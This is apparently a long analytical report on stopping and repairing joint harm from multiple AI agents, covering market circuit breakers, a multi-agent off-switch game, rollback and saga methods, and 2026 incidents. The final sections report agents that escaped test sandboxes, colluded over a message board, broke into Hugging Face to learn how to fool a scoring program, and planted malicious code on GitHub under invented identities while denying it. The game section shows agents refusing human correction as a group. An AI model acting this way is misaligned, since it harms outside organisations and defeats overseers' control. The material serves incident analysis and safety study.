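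High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, competing with the fund for buyers. Their rapid trading also raised the volume, which led the fund's algorithm to sell faster. But much of this volume came from programs passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They traded much as they had on the previous three days, so their usual strategy became harmful only in combination with the fund's large sale and the shortage of other buyers.

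At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is designed to interrupt a chain in which falling prices set off stop-loss orders (instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level), and these sales push prices down further. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but couldn't complete a trade. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. After trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

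The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so afterward, while prices were rising. The pause seems to have broken the feedback loop without stopping the program that helped start it. But this was one event, and buyers might have returned at that price anyway.

The five-second pause applied only to futures. In the share markets, the sudden fall triggered automatic pauses in the trading programs of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Staff then had to decide whether to continue. They worried that the prices might be wrong, and that exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave their firms with only one side of a deal. Many firms reduced their offers or withdrew. These decisions protected each firm, but together they removed nearly all the buyers for some shares.

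Some sell orders then went through at placeholder quotes as low as one cent, which trading firms post because they are required to quote prices and don't expect anyone to accept. Some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The firms' separate stops had spread the harm because nobody coordinated when they would leave the market or return.

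### Whether market pauses work

The United States already had a rule for halting all share trading. According to the SEC, the Dow Jones index fell to 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger a halt. Regulators later tightened the rule, and since 2013 a fall of either 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 has stopped share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

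New rules also covered single shares. The first version, described in Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, paused trading in a share after its price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced it with moving price bands. Trades outside a share's band can't go through, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The bands block a trade at one cent before it happens, whereas the first version took effect only after a large price move.

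The record since then is mixed. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares. Encyclopedia.pub describes the rules introduced after 2010 as inadequate that day. There were more than 1,200 trading pauses in individual shares and funds, and a pause in one made it harder to price others that depended on it. A similar problem could occur if a platform froze a flight booking but left the connected hotel and car bookings active.

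Market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when the 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days and the market never reached the 13 per cent limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed trading, although its members had helped to design and run the system. A halt can interrupt a loop between trading programs, but traders may still have good reason to sell afterwards, and prices did fall further after the halt on some of those days.

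An approaching pause can also make matters worse if traders hurry to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. On the rule's fourth day, the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators then suspended the rule. Many people blamed the magnet effect, but the market was also falling for other reasons, and the two limits were unusually close together. The American working group found little sign of the magnet effect in March 2020.

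AI agents could rush to act before a stop if their operators know the limit that triggers it, though nobody appears to have measured this. Slowing the agents gradually would give them less reason to hurry than stopping them suddenly at a known point.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Agents might also act early to avoid a decision by a human overseer. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that would each accept correction when alone can refuse it as a group. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, but Agrawal and colleagues consider its results limited to two simpler cases.

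The starting point is a model with one agent, which can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or block its action. The human knows what the action is worth and the agent has only an estimate, so waiting helps to prevent harmful actions. But the human sometimes chooses wrongly, and an agent that is confident enough expects to do better by acting. If its estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent waits when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. The agent is therefore more willing to wait when it is more uncertain or the human is more reliable.

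The version for groups mainly covers two agents under one human. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. Both receive the same actual payoff, but they may have different beliefs about what it will be. Each knows the other's beliefs, and neither agent's beliefs change.

In the paper's example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. The table shows what each agent expects from every combination, with agent 1's figure first.

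| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, because it expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. The same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so each agent accepts correction when alone. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, since it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. The only stable outcome in which each agent makes a definite choice is that both launch without the manager's approval, although both expect less from this than from waiting together. Waiting is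 unattractive because the manager might mistakenly run only the other agent's campaign, and each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money.

The margins here are tiny, with 0.48 only just below the limit of 0.5 for waiting alone, so the example shows that the failure can occur but not how often. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that it can't occur if the value of several actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values and each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone. This holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from an exact sum can break it. For example, if acting together adds 0.15 to the total, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 will no longer wait once it expects the other to act, because its action then adds 0.55, which is above the limit. Agrawal and colleagues say the failure also appears under several other ways of combining values, but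 they leave those plots to a later version of the paper.

The paper doesn't test any language-model agents, and real agents can often communicate, revise their beliefs and answer to different operators. An earlier version comes closer to the case of different operators with an informal example about two nations' cyber-defence systems. Agrawal and colleagues give each side 6 points if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without waiting. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by waiting if the other waits and by acting if the other acts, so reliable proof that the other had stopped would help. Such proof wouldn't help in the advertising example, because agent 1 prefers to launch even if it knows that agent 2 is waiting.

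In both examples, the agents can act without approval. If a booking platform blocks changes, they can no longer do so, at least for bookings on that platform. This is a reason to prefer a platform block to a stop that relies on each agent's consent.

### Risks of automatic stops

The main argument for automatic stops is speed. The E-Mini lost 1.7 per cent in the 15 seconds before its pause, and no group of operators could have discussed what to do in that time. But an automatic stop can do harm when nothing is wrong, and real conflicts may be rare. Suppose a booking platform handles 10,000 trips a day and ten involve a harmful conflict. A trigger that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other trips would cause about 100 false alarms a day. This may be acceptable if each alarm freezes one trip for a minute, but closing the platform each time would be absurd. Staff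 may also start to ignore a trigger that is usually wrong.

People can manipulate a trigger as well. A dishonest seller might create duplicate bookings to freeze a competitor's customers, or keep its own agents' activity just below the limit. Financial markets have had a related problem with spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders he intends to cancel. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and manipulation, partly over orders he placed shortly before the Flash Crash. How much those orders contributed to the crash is disputed. A platform could require a second, independent sign of trouble before a long stop, but real damage would have more time to spread while the platform waited.

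Stops can also hurt people who had no part in the conflict. A customer may have paid for a flight and not yet received a ticket, or sold one item to pay for another that she can no longer buy. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges met once the market had closed and agreed to cancel trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from their earlier level, so a sale at a 59 per cent loss stood. Nobody trading that afternoon could have known what the cutoff would be. Announcing such rules in advance would make it easier for firms to keep trading. A platform for agents could also keep cancellations and refunds open during a stop.

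These risks grow the longer a stop lasts and the more it covers, so it is reasonable to let software freeze a single booking for a few minutes but require a person's approval for anything longer or wider. The platform also needs a default for when nobody responds in time. Ending the freeze could let the damage resume, while extending it could make the traveller miss her flight, so the default should depend on which harm would be harder to repair.

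## How joint damage is undone or made good

Stopping the agents prevents further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done. After all three agents are stopped, the traveller has still lost $900, and nobody has decided which of her bookings to keep.

Operators can erase an action, offset it, or compensate the person it harmed. Erasing, which programmers call rollback, restores the earlier state as if nothing had happened. An operator can usually roll back its own files and database entries if it kept the old versions. Offsetting counters the action with a new one and leaves the original on record. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a 2011 survey by Colombo and Pace, gives the example of a bank transfer. Sending the money back still leaves two transfers on the statement, and the bank may charge a fee. Compensating a person means giving her something for a loss that remains,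 such as $300 for a hotel night she can't get back.

Computer scientists also use "compensation" to mean offsetting an earlier action, which is confusing because the harmed person may still receive nothing. For example, an agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket has compensated correctly in this sense, even though it recovers no money.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit, a standard database method, avoids half-finished jobs that would need repair by making several systems either all carry out a change or all refuse it. In the first phase, a coordinator checks whether each participant can do its part. Before confirming that it can, a participant must lock whatever the change affects and save enough information to finish the job even after a crash. In the second phase, the coordinator instructs all participants to make the change if every one confirmed, and otherwise to abandon it.

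For a trip, the airline would hold a seat and the hotel a room, and both would confirm only if both were available. If the coordinator crashes after both have agreed, the airline can't release the seat, because the coordinator may already have told the hotel to confirm, and it can't confirm the seat, because the coordinator may have told the hotel to abandon the trip. The seat stays locked until the coordinator recovers. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) cite this risk of blocking and the overhead of coordination as reasons to use a different method for agents. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* adds that a shared lock can be impossible to obtain when the network fails.

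Independent operators also have commercial reasons to refuse. An airline would let someone else's computer control how long a seat stays unsold, and a competitor could keep its seats off sale by starting trip bookings and never finishing them.

Two-phase commit also doesn't help when every system works properly but the decision is wrong. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes transactions that appeared correct when the system ran them and turned out to be mistakes only because of facts discovered later. B's purchase was this kind of mistake. The seat was available and the payment was valid, so a two-phase commit between the agency, the bank and the seller would have approved it.

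### Sagas

Long database jobs kept records locked and delayed shorter jobs. To solve this, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in *Sagas* (1987) splitting a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. Each step has a compensating action, C1, C2, and so on. If step Tj fails, the system offsets the completed steps by running their compensating actions in reverse order, from Cj−1 back to C1.

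Chang and Geng illustrate this with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The steps are the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and the flight home. If Cologne has no rooms, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight out. It doesn't need to cancel the Cologne hotel, which was never booked. The customer ends up roughly where she started, apart from any cancellation fees.

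Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps build on earlier ones. In an example from Colombo and Pace, a bookshop takes a book out of stock, packs it while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop unpacks the book and refunds the customer, and only then returns the book to stock. If it updated the stock first and the unpacking failed, its records would list the book as available while it was still in a parcel.

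Sagas avoid long locks, but other people can see each step and act on it before the whole job has succeeded.

### When a repair fails or comes too late

A compensating action can itself fail. For example, a bank might reject a refund because the customer has closed her account. If the failure looks temporary, the software can retry with the same request identifier so that the customer doesn't receive two refunds. Some formal models let compensating actions have compensating actions of their own, but Colombo and Pace say that real cases rarely need this. In their bookshop example, the system notifies a person instead.

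Sagas depend on knowing whether each step happened, so if the result of a payment is unknown, the agent has to check with the bank before refunding it.

Repair is harder when someone has already relied on the original action. Colombo and Pace describe a transfer of €100 into an account, followed by a transfer of €90 out of it that may have been possible only because of the first. If the bank later takes back the €100, the account may be overdrawn. Taking back the €90 as well would hurt a recipient who did nothing wrong.

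The operators can then either keep reversing actions along the chain or accept the later actions and work forward from the present state. Working forward is often kinder. If the hotel has given the traveller's room to another guest, finding her another room is better than evicting that guest, who would become a second affected party.

To make this choice, the operators have to know which actions depended on which. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that someone who later finds a false record could list all the actions that need offsetting. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any rollback mechanism, and none measured whether an agent could reverse its actions after its permission had lapsed. That missing measurement matters because withdrawing an agent's credentials is one of the main ways to stop it.

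*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes putting the compensating action inside the capability token, the digital permission that an agent carries into another organisation's system. A token for booking a room would also include the means to cancel the booking. If the cancellation exists only in one organisation's plan, the other organisation's agent has no remedy to carry out. The paper calls its own claim "highly contestable". One objection is that planning repairs is a separate job from granting permissions. Tokens that work without an online check are also hard to revoke or update quickly, which is a problem if the right repair changes.

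### Rollback for language-model agents

SagaLLM applies the saga method to groups of language-model agents. It stores completed actions and their dependencies outside the model, and separate agents check each new plan against the recorded constraints. In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared it with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four planning problems.

In one planning problem, friends have to collect people and run errands in Boston before a wedding. At 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver named Pat set out for the airport after the accident alert, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that loses track of what has happened can't reliably undo it, which is a good reason to keep the log of actions outside the model.

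Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though they also describe o1's cautious plan as feasible. They compare individual plans and give no success rates over repeated trials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The trip to Berlin is a design example, and the experiments involved no live bookings, so they don't show whether agents could get a real hotel to reverse a cancellation.

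*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested rollback on failures in cloud software. The system has separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a bad repair. Before each repair attempt, the software records the current state and a severity score, which is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The repair agent can then run up to 20 commands. If the score has risen by the end, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest; otherwise, the changes stay.

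STRATUS lets a repair make things worse for a while, but undoes it if the score ends up worse than it started. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the score (higher is worse) from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a bad software version raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the score returns to 15. As long as the undo works perfectly and nothing else changes the system, no completed attempt can leave the score above its starting level. To keep undo possible, STRATUS blocks actions it can't reverse or substitutes safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup when an agent tries to delete it.

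On two sets of test failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, in tests using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. *SREGym* (2026) later tested it on other failures with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its best result, STRATUS repaired the failure in 78.5 per cent of runs, but it both repaired the failure and found the correct cause in only 54.8 per cent. In nearly a quarter of runs, then, it fixed the problem without correctly explaining it. This can happen because restarting a program or reversing a recent change often works whatever the cause.

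STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time. If another company's agent could change the same service between the checkpoint and the undo, restoring the old state might erase that agent's work too. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult once an action affects outside systems.

Later systems differ in whether a language model writes the repair. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM relies on a model to generate compensating actions when it builds the plan. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) avoids this because model-based planning is expensive and prone to hallucination. Developers instead pair each action with its opposite in advance, and ordinary code runs the opposites from the log, starting with the last action. This code won't invent a refund, but it can detect that the hotel has given the room to someone else only if someone programmed it to check.

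Another approach is to check before acting whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* gives each proposed action a graded reversibility score and, according to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), rejects actions that score below a threshold. *Can You Undo It?* proposes that every tool declare how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what the reversal costs and how long it remains possible. Its evaluation applies these declarations to recordings of earlier agent runs, so it doesn't show how agents would behave if they had the declarations while working.

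### Repairing the traveller's trip

A full rollback would be the wrong repair for the traveller. Reversing C's cancellation, B's purchase and A's rebooking would leave her where she was just after the airline cancelled her flight, with a hotel room and no way to get there. The operators instead have to agree on a desired end state, which may never have existed before.

Suppose the booking platform has frozen a traveler's trip and will allow only repairs that the operators have assigned. The operators then pool their records of it. The airline's records show agent A's new flight, and the agency's show agent B's $600 purchase and the cancelled hotel room. Agent C's records show that it meant to cancel only B's flight. The operators can tell that the room was cancelled by accident only by combining these records.

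The obvious goal is for her to fly on A's ticket, have her hotel night and get the $600 back. Each repair needs one operator responsible for getting it done.

| Repair | Owner | Check before acting | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A's flight | Airline | The ticket is still valid | The airline's system shows one confirmed seat |
| Restore the hotel night | Agency | The room is still free | The hotel confirms her name and dates |
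| Return the $600 | Agency | Nobody has refunded it yet | The bank shows the credit |

If the room is gone, the agency can find a similar one or pay her the $300. It can also pay her the $600 even though the seller keeps the fare. She shouldn't have to wait for a decision on who finally bears the cost.

The operators should check the plan with her before anyone acts. She may have arranged to stay with a friend, and restoring the hotel room would then be another purchase she doesn't want.

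To close the case, the operators compare the bookings and bank records with the agreed end state. The agents have to reread the bookings before they restart, since C may still be working from two itineraries. Finally, the traveller should receive one message explaining what the operators restored and what they couldn't.

Without one named owner for a refund, two agents trying to help can easily pay it twice. Suppose agent A has instructions to reimburse costs caused by cancelled flights, while agent B has instructions to refund duplicate bookings. If both pay for the same $600 loss, the traveller receives $1,200, and someone has to ask her to return $600 that she may already have spent.

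The opposite can also happen, where both agents follow their rules and she gets nothing. Suppose A pays only what the agency refuses to refund, and B pays only what the airline refuses to reimburse. Each asks the other for a decision, learns that the claim is pending, and waits.

A deadline can pass responsibility for a repair to another party. For example, if a travel agency hasn't paid a refund by noon on Friday, the airline could become responsible for paying it. But the agency's payment might already be on its way at noon, so the agency should record that the refund has started before sending it. If the airline finds that record, it should confirm with the agency's bank that the payment failed before paying the refund itself. Payment software already uses similar precautions, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure with language-model agents from separate operators.

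### Harm that nobody can reverse

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if no other action can compensate for it or if the cost of compensating would be prohibitive. A missed hotel night, for example, is irreversible only because of the cost, since a company could replace it by paying for another trip. Leaked data is irreversible even if money is available, because paying people can't make them forget it.

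Suppose one agent puts a customer's travel dates in a shared calendar, and another puts her home address in a delivery file that the same people can read. Together the two entries show when her house will be empty. Deleting them prevents new people from reading them but doesn't affect copies. Other agents may have the information in their working text or long-term memory, which the two agents' operators can't search. A recipient can promise to delete everything, but the deletion is hard to verify.

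Operators can most easily limit the harm from leaked data when the data can be replaced, as with a password or a card number. They can do little about a leaked date of birth or medical diagnosis. If the agents spread a false statement, the correction has to reach everyone who received the original, and somebody should review any decisions based on it. For example, a lender that rejected a customer because of a false report of debt may not reconsider when the report is corrected.

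Notice lets people protect themselves. The customer can ask a neighbour to watch her house only if she hears about the leak before she leaves, so it makes sense to tell her before the investigation is complete. Payment can cover new locks or stolen property. It can also be a way to acknowledge fear or embarrassment, though it isn't clear that any amount makes up for them.

An apology can include useful information, though it restores nothing material. When it is too late to stop a shipment, the bookshop in Colombo and Pace sends the customer an apology that explains the situation, so she at least knows the parcel is coming. When several operators are involved, they should agree on the facts before apologising, because otherwise three agents could send her three conflicting accounts.

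### Cancellation windows

A cancellation window is a period in which someone can withdraw an action before it becomes final. Some windows delay the action. Gmail's "undo send", for example, holds an email for up to 30 seconds because Gmail can't recall it once it is sent. Other windows let the action take effect at once but allow free cancellation for a while. In the United States, airlines must either hold a fare without payment for 24 hours or allow free cancellation for 24 hours after booking, but only when the flight is at least a week away.

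*Cordon* (Dong, 2026) applies the delay to agents. The software holds back an agent's effects on outside systems until it has checked the task as a whole, so it can catch combinations of actions that look harmless one at a time. Dong reports fewer failures with irreversible effects and only a modest increase in approvals and delay. But if the airline and the agency each ran their own copy, the two copies could still approve both A's and B's bookings unless the companies shared information during the delay.

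Delays add up when one action depends on another. If a trip needs five bookings, each takes ten minutes to become final, and each must wait for the one before it, booking the whole trip takes 50 minutes. A single ten-minute wait at the end would be quicker, but the sellers would have to hold all five bookings until it ended.

A window is worthwhile only if mistakes are common enough. Suppose it costs an average of $5 per booking in lost sales and higher fares, and reliably catches duplicates that would each waste $600. It pays for itself only if more than one booking in 120 is a duplicate. Duplicates are probably rarer than that among ordinary bookings, but they might well be more common just after a cancelled flight, when several agents may be trying to help. A platform could therefore require a window only when another agent has recently changed the same trip, or when an action is expensive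 and hard to reverse.

Free cancellation also encourages waste, since an agent could book ten flights and cancel nine, making the flights look full to other customers. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that making reversible steps very easy to undo changes how agents and people treat irreversible ones. For example, an agent may get used to booking first and checking later, and then do the same with a nonrefundable ticket.

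## How operators handled the agent incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and the UK government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), disclosed that agents had acted against outside people or organisations without permission. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece on official guidance issued that October, counts roughly 30 disclosed cases at the four companies, all from training or tests. About half reached an outside party. The writer is an executive at Mitiga, a security vendor, so his figures are weaker evidence than the detailed accounts that OpenAI, Hugging Face and AISI have published about their own incidents.

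### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and use security flaws. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But they shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May and the first internet access through the server to 26 May, when models were still in training. One of its teams noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

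The server failed on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which came online early on 6 July. Security tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

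The repair fixed known flaws in the server but did not address the larger problem that agents in separate tests were working together. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had linked it to ExploitGym in June. OpenAI had authority over every agent involved but failed to pass this information between groups of its own staff. It has since promised severity levels that trigger escalation, and clearer rules on who can pause activity, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

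### Two investigations of one attack

On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems. They took more credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores, because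 they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't make.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Although it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on, it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

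It is less clear what ended the attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it, but Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped considerably by the morning of 12 July because many test runs had ended, including those of every agent they identified as a central coordinator. Hugging Face may therefore have contained an attack that was already weakening.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions from 9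 to 13 July. The reconstruction starts two days before the break-in because the agents first moved through other organisations' systems.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI received a security alert about its package server and saw no connection to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced.

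Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Each company held part of the evidence, as the airline and the travel agency did in the traveller's case. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, mentioning it then could have saved up to three days.

### Ten days to stop every agent

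OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of a research cluster.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind the attack. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had since found. Although OpenAI controlled all of these agents, it needed ten days to find and stop them. Operators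 should treat an early report that everything has stopped as provisional.

Stopping agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. Old keys, accounts and notes can help later agents continue, so containment includes removing them.

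OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, a day after telling Hugging Face. A week later it added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners. It also clarified that the "pre-release" model in its first statement was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such dated corrections because they preserve a record of what a company knew at each point.

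The full technical report followed on 26 August, the same day as the report by Wijk and colleagues. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid by the company, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and its own investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit. The response times given here therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

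### AISI and GitHub

AISI gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

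In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub and invented several people to make the code look trustworthy. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, credits a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with warning the project's maintainer. The agent then denied the accusation and used a second account to defend itself. The student had recognised the danger while the agent was still running, but he could not tell from its invented identities who could switch it off.

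The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. This was much faster than OpenAI's response to its July alert, but AISI had an easier job because its alert pointed to a single evaluation, while OpenAI's alert concerned accounts on a server that many agents shared.

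AISI could end the runs, but it also needed GitHub's help because its agents had created accounts and code on the platform. The two organisations removed this material together and notified the users the agent had dealt with. A law firm's comparison of the incidents, published on Mondaq, adds that GitHub suspended the agent's account. The clean-up was urgent because one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents had found and used these accounts.

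AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. AISI says that in several cases only individual people's vigilance prevented something worse.

### Who controlled the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. According to TechRadar, the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Each company may have assumed the other had closed the connection.

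Meta has described a similar fault in its own case, in which it supplied the model and the testing firm Irregular controlled the part of the setup that failed. Irregular was also involved in Google's case, though its role there is less clear. The Mitiga executive says Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and Google took roughly four months to confirm it. In both cases, it is unclear who first noticed the breach and who could have stopped the run.

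It is also unclear whether anyone passed the finding from one developer to the others. In mid-August, Dubach reported that OpenAI described its own incidents involving Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If Google's confirmation came about four months after May, some information about problems in Irregular's tests was public before then. But this doesn't show that anyone warned Google directly, and Google may already have been investigating.

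An evaluator that works for several developers is well placed to give such a warning. If it finds an open connection in one client's test, it can check the other clients' tests for the same mistake. Each client can usually see only its own tests. Irregular, which has promised a white paper, said in a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* that recent discoveries had pushed the industry to investigate more deeply. Some of the later disclosures may therefore have come from developers searching their old tests, which would also explain some of the long delays.

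### Influence between agents and shared control of one agent

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of agents influencing one another. Agents assigned each other tasks and usually waited when another agent asked them to. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

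The message board let agents share credentials and techniques that few of them would have found alone. This doesn't show that the board turned well-behaved agents into attackers. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The Anthropic and Meta cases, as far as the companies have described them, involved several organisations sharing control of one agent. The developer supplied the model, and a partner ran or configured part of the test. In the AISI case, some agents reused other agents' accounts, and control was also divided between AISI, which ran the agents, and the developers, which had allowed AISI to switch off their filters.

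These two problems require different responses. When agents influence one another, the operator has to stop all of them, close their channel and remove the material they left for others. When two organisations share control of an agent, stopping that agent may be enough, but both need to know beforehand which of them can stop it and who is monitoring it. Treating the Meta case as a problem of rogue groups would miss the faulty internet connection. A better firewall alone wouldn't have dealt with the notes that AISI's agents left on GitHub, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

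It is less clear how well these responses would work for agents in ordinary business. OpenAI and AISI could end their tests without interrupting service to customers. An airline that stopped all its agents would strand passengers who had nothing to do with the incident, so it would probably hesitate for longer. OpenAI and AISI could also read detailed records of what their agents had done, and Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run its own AI investigation, whereas a small hotel would have neither the records nor the resources to investigate.

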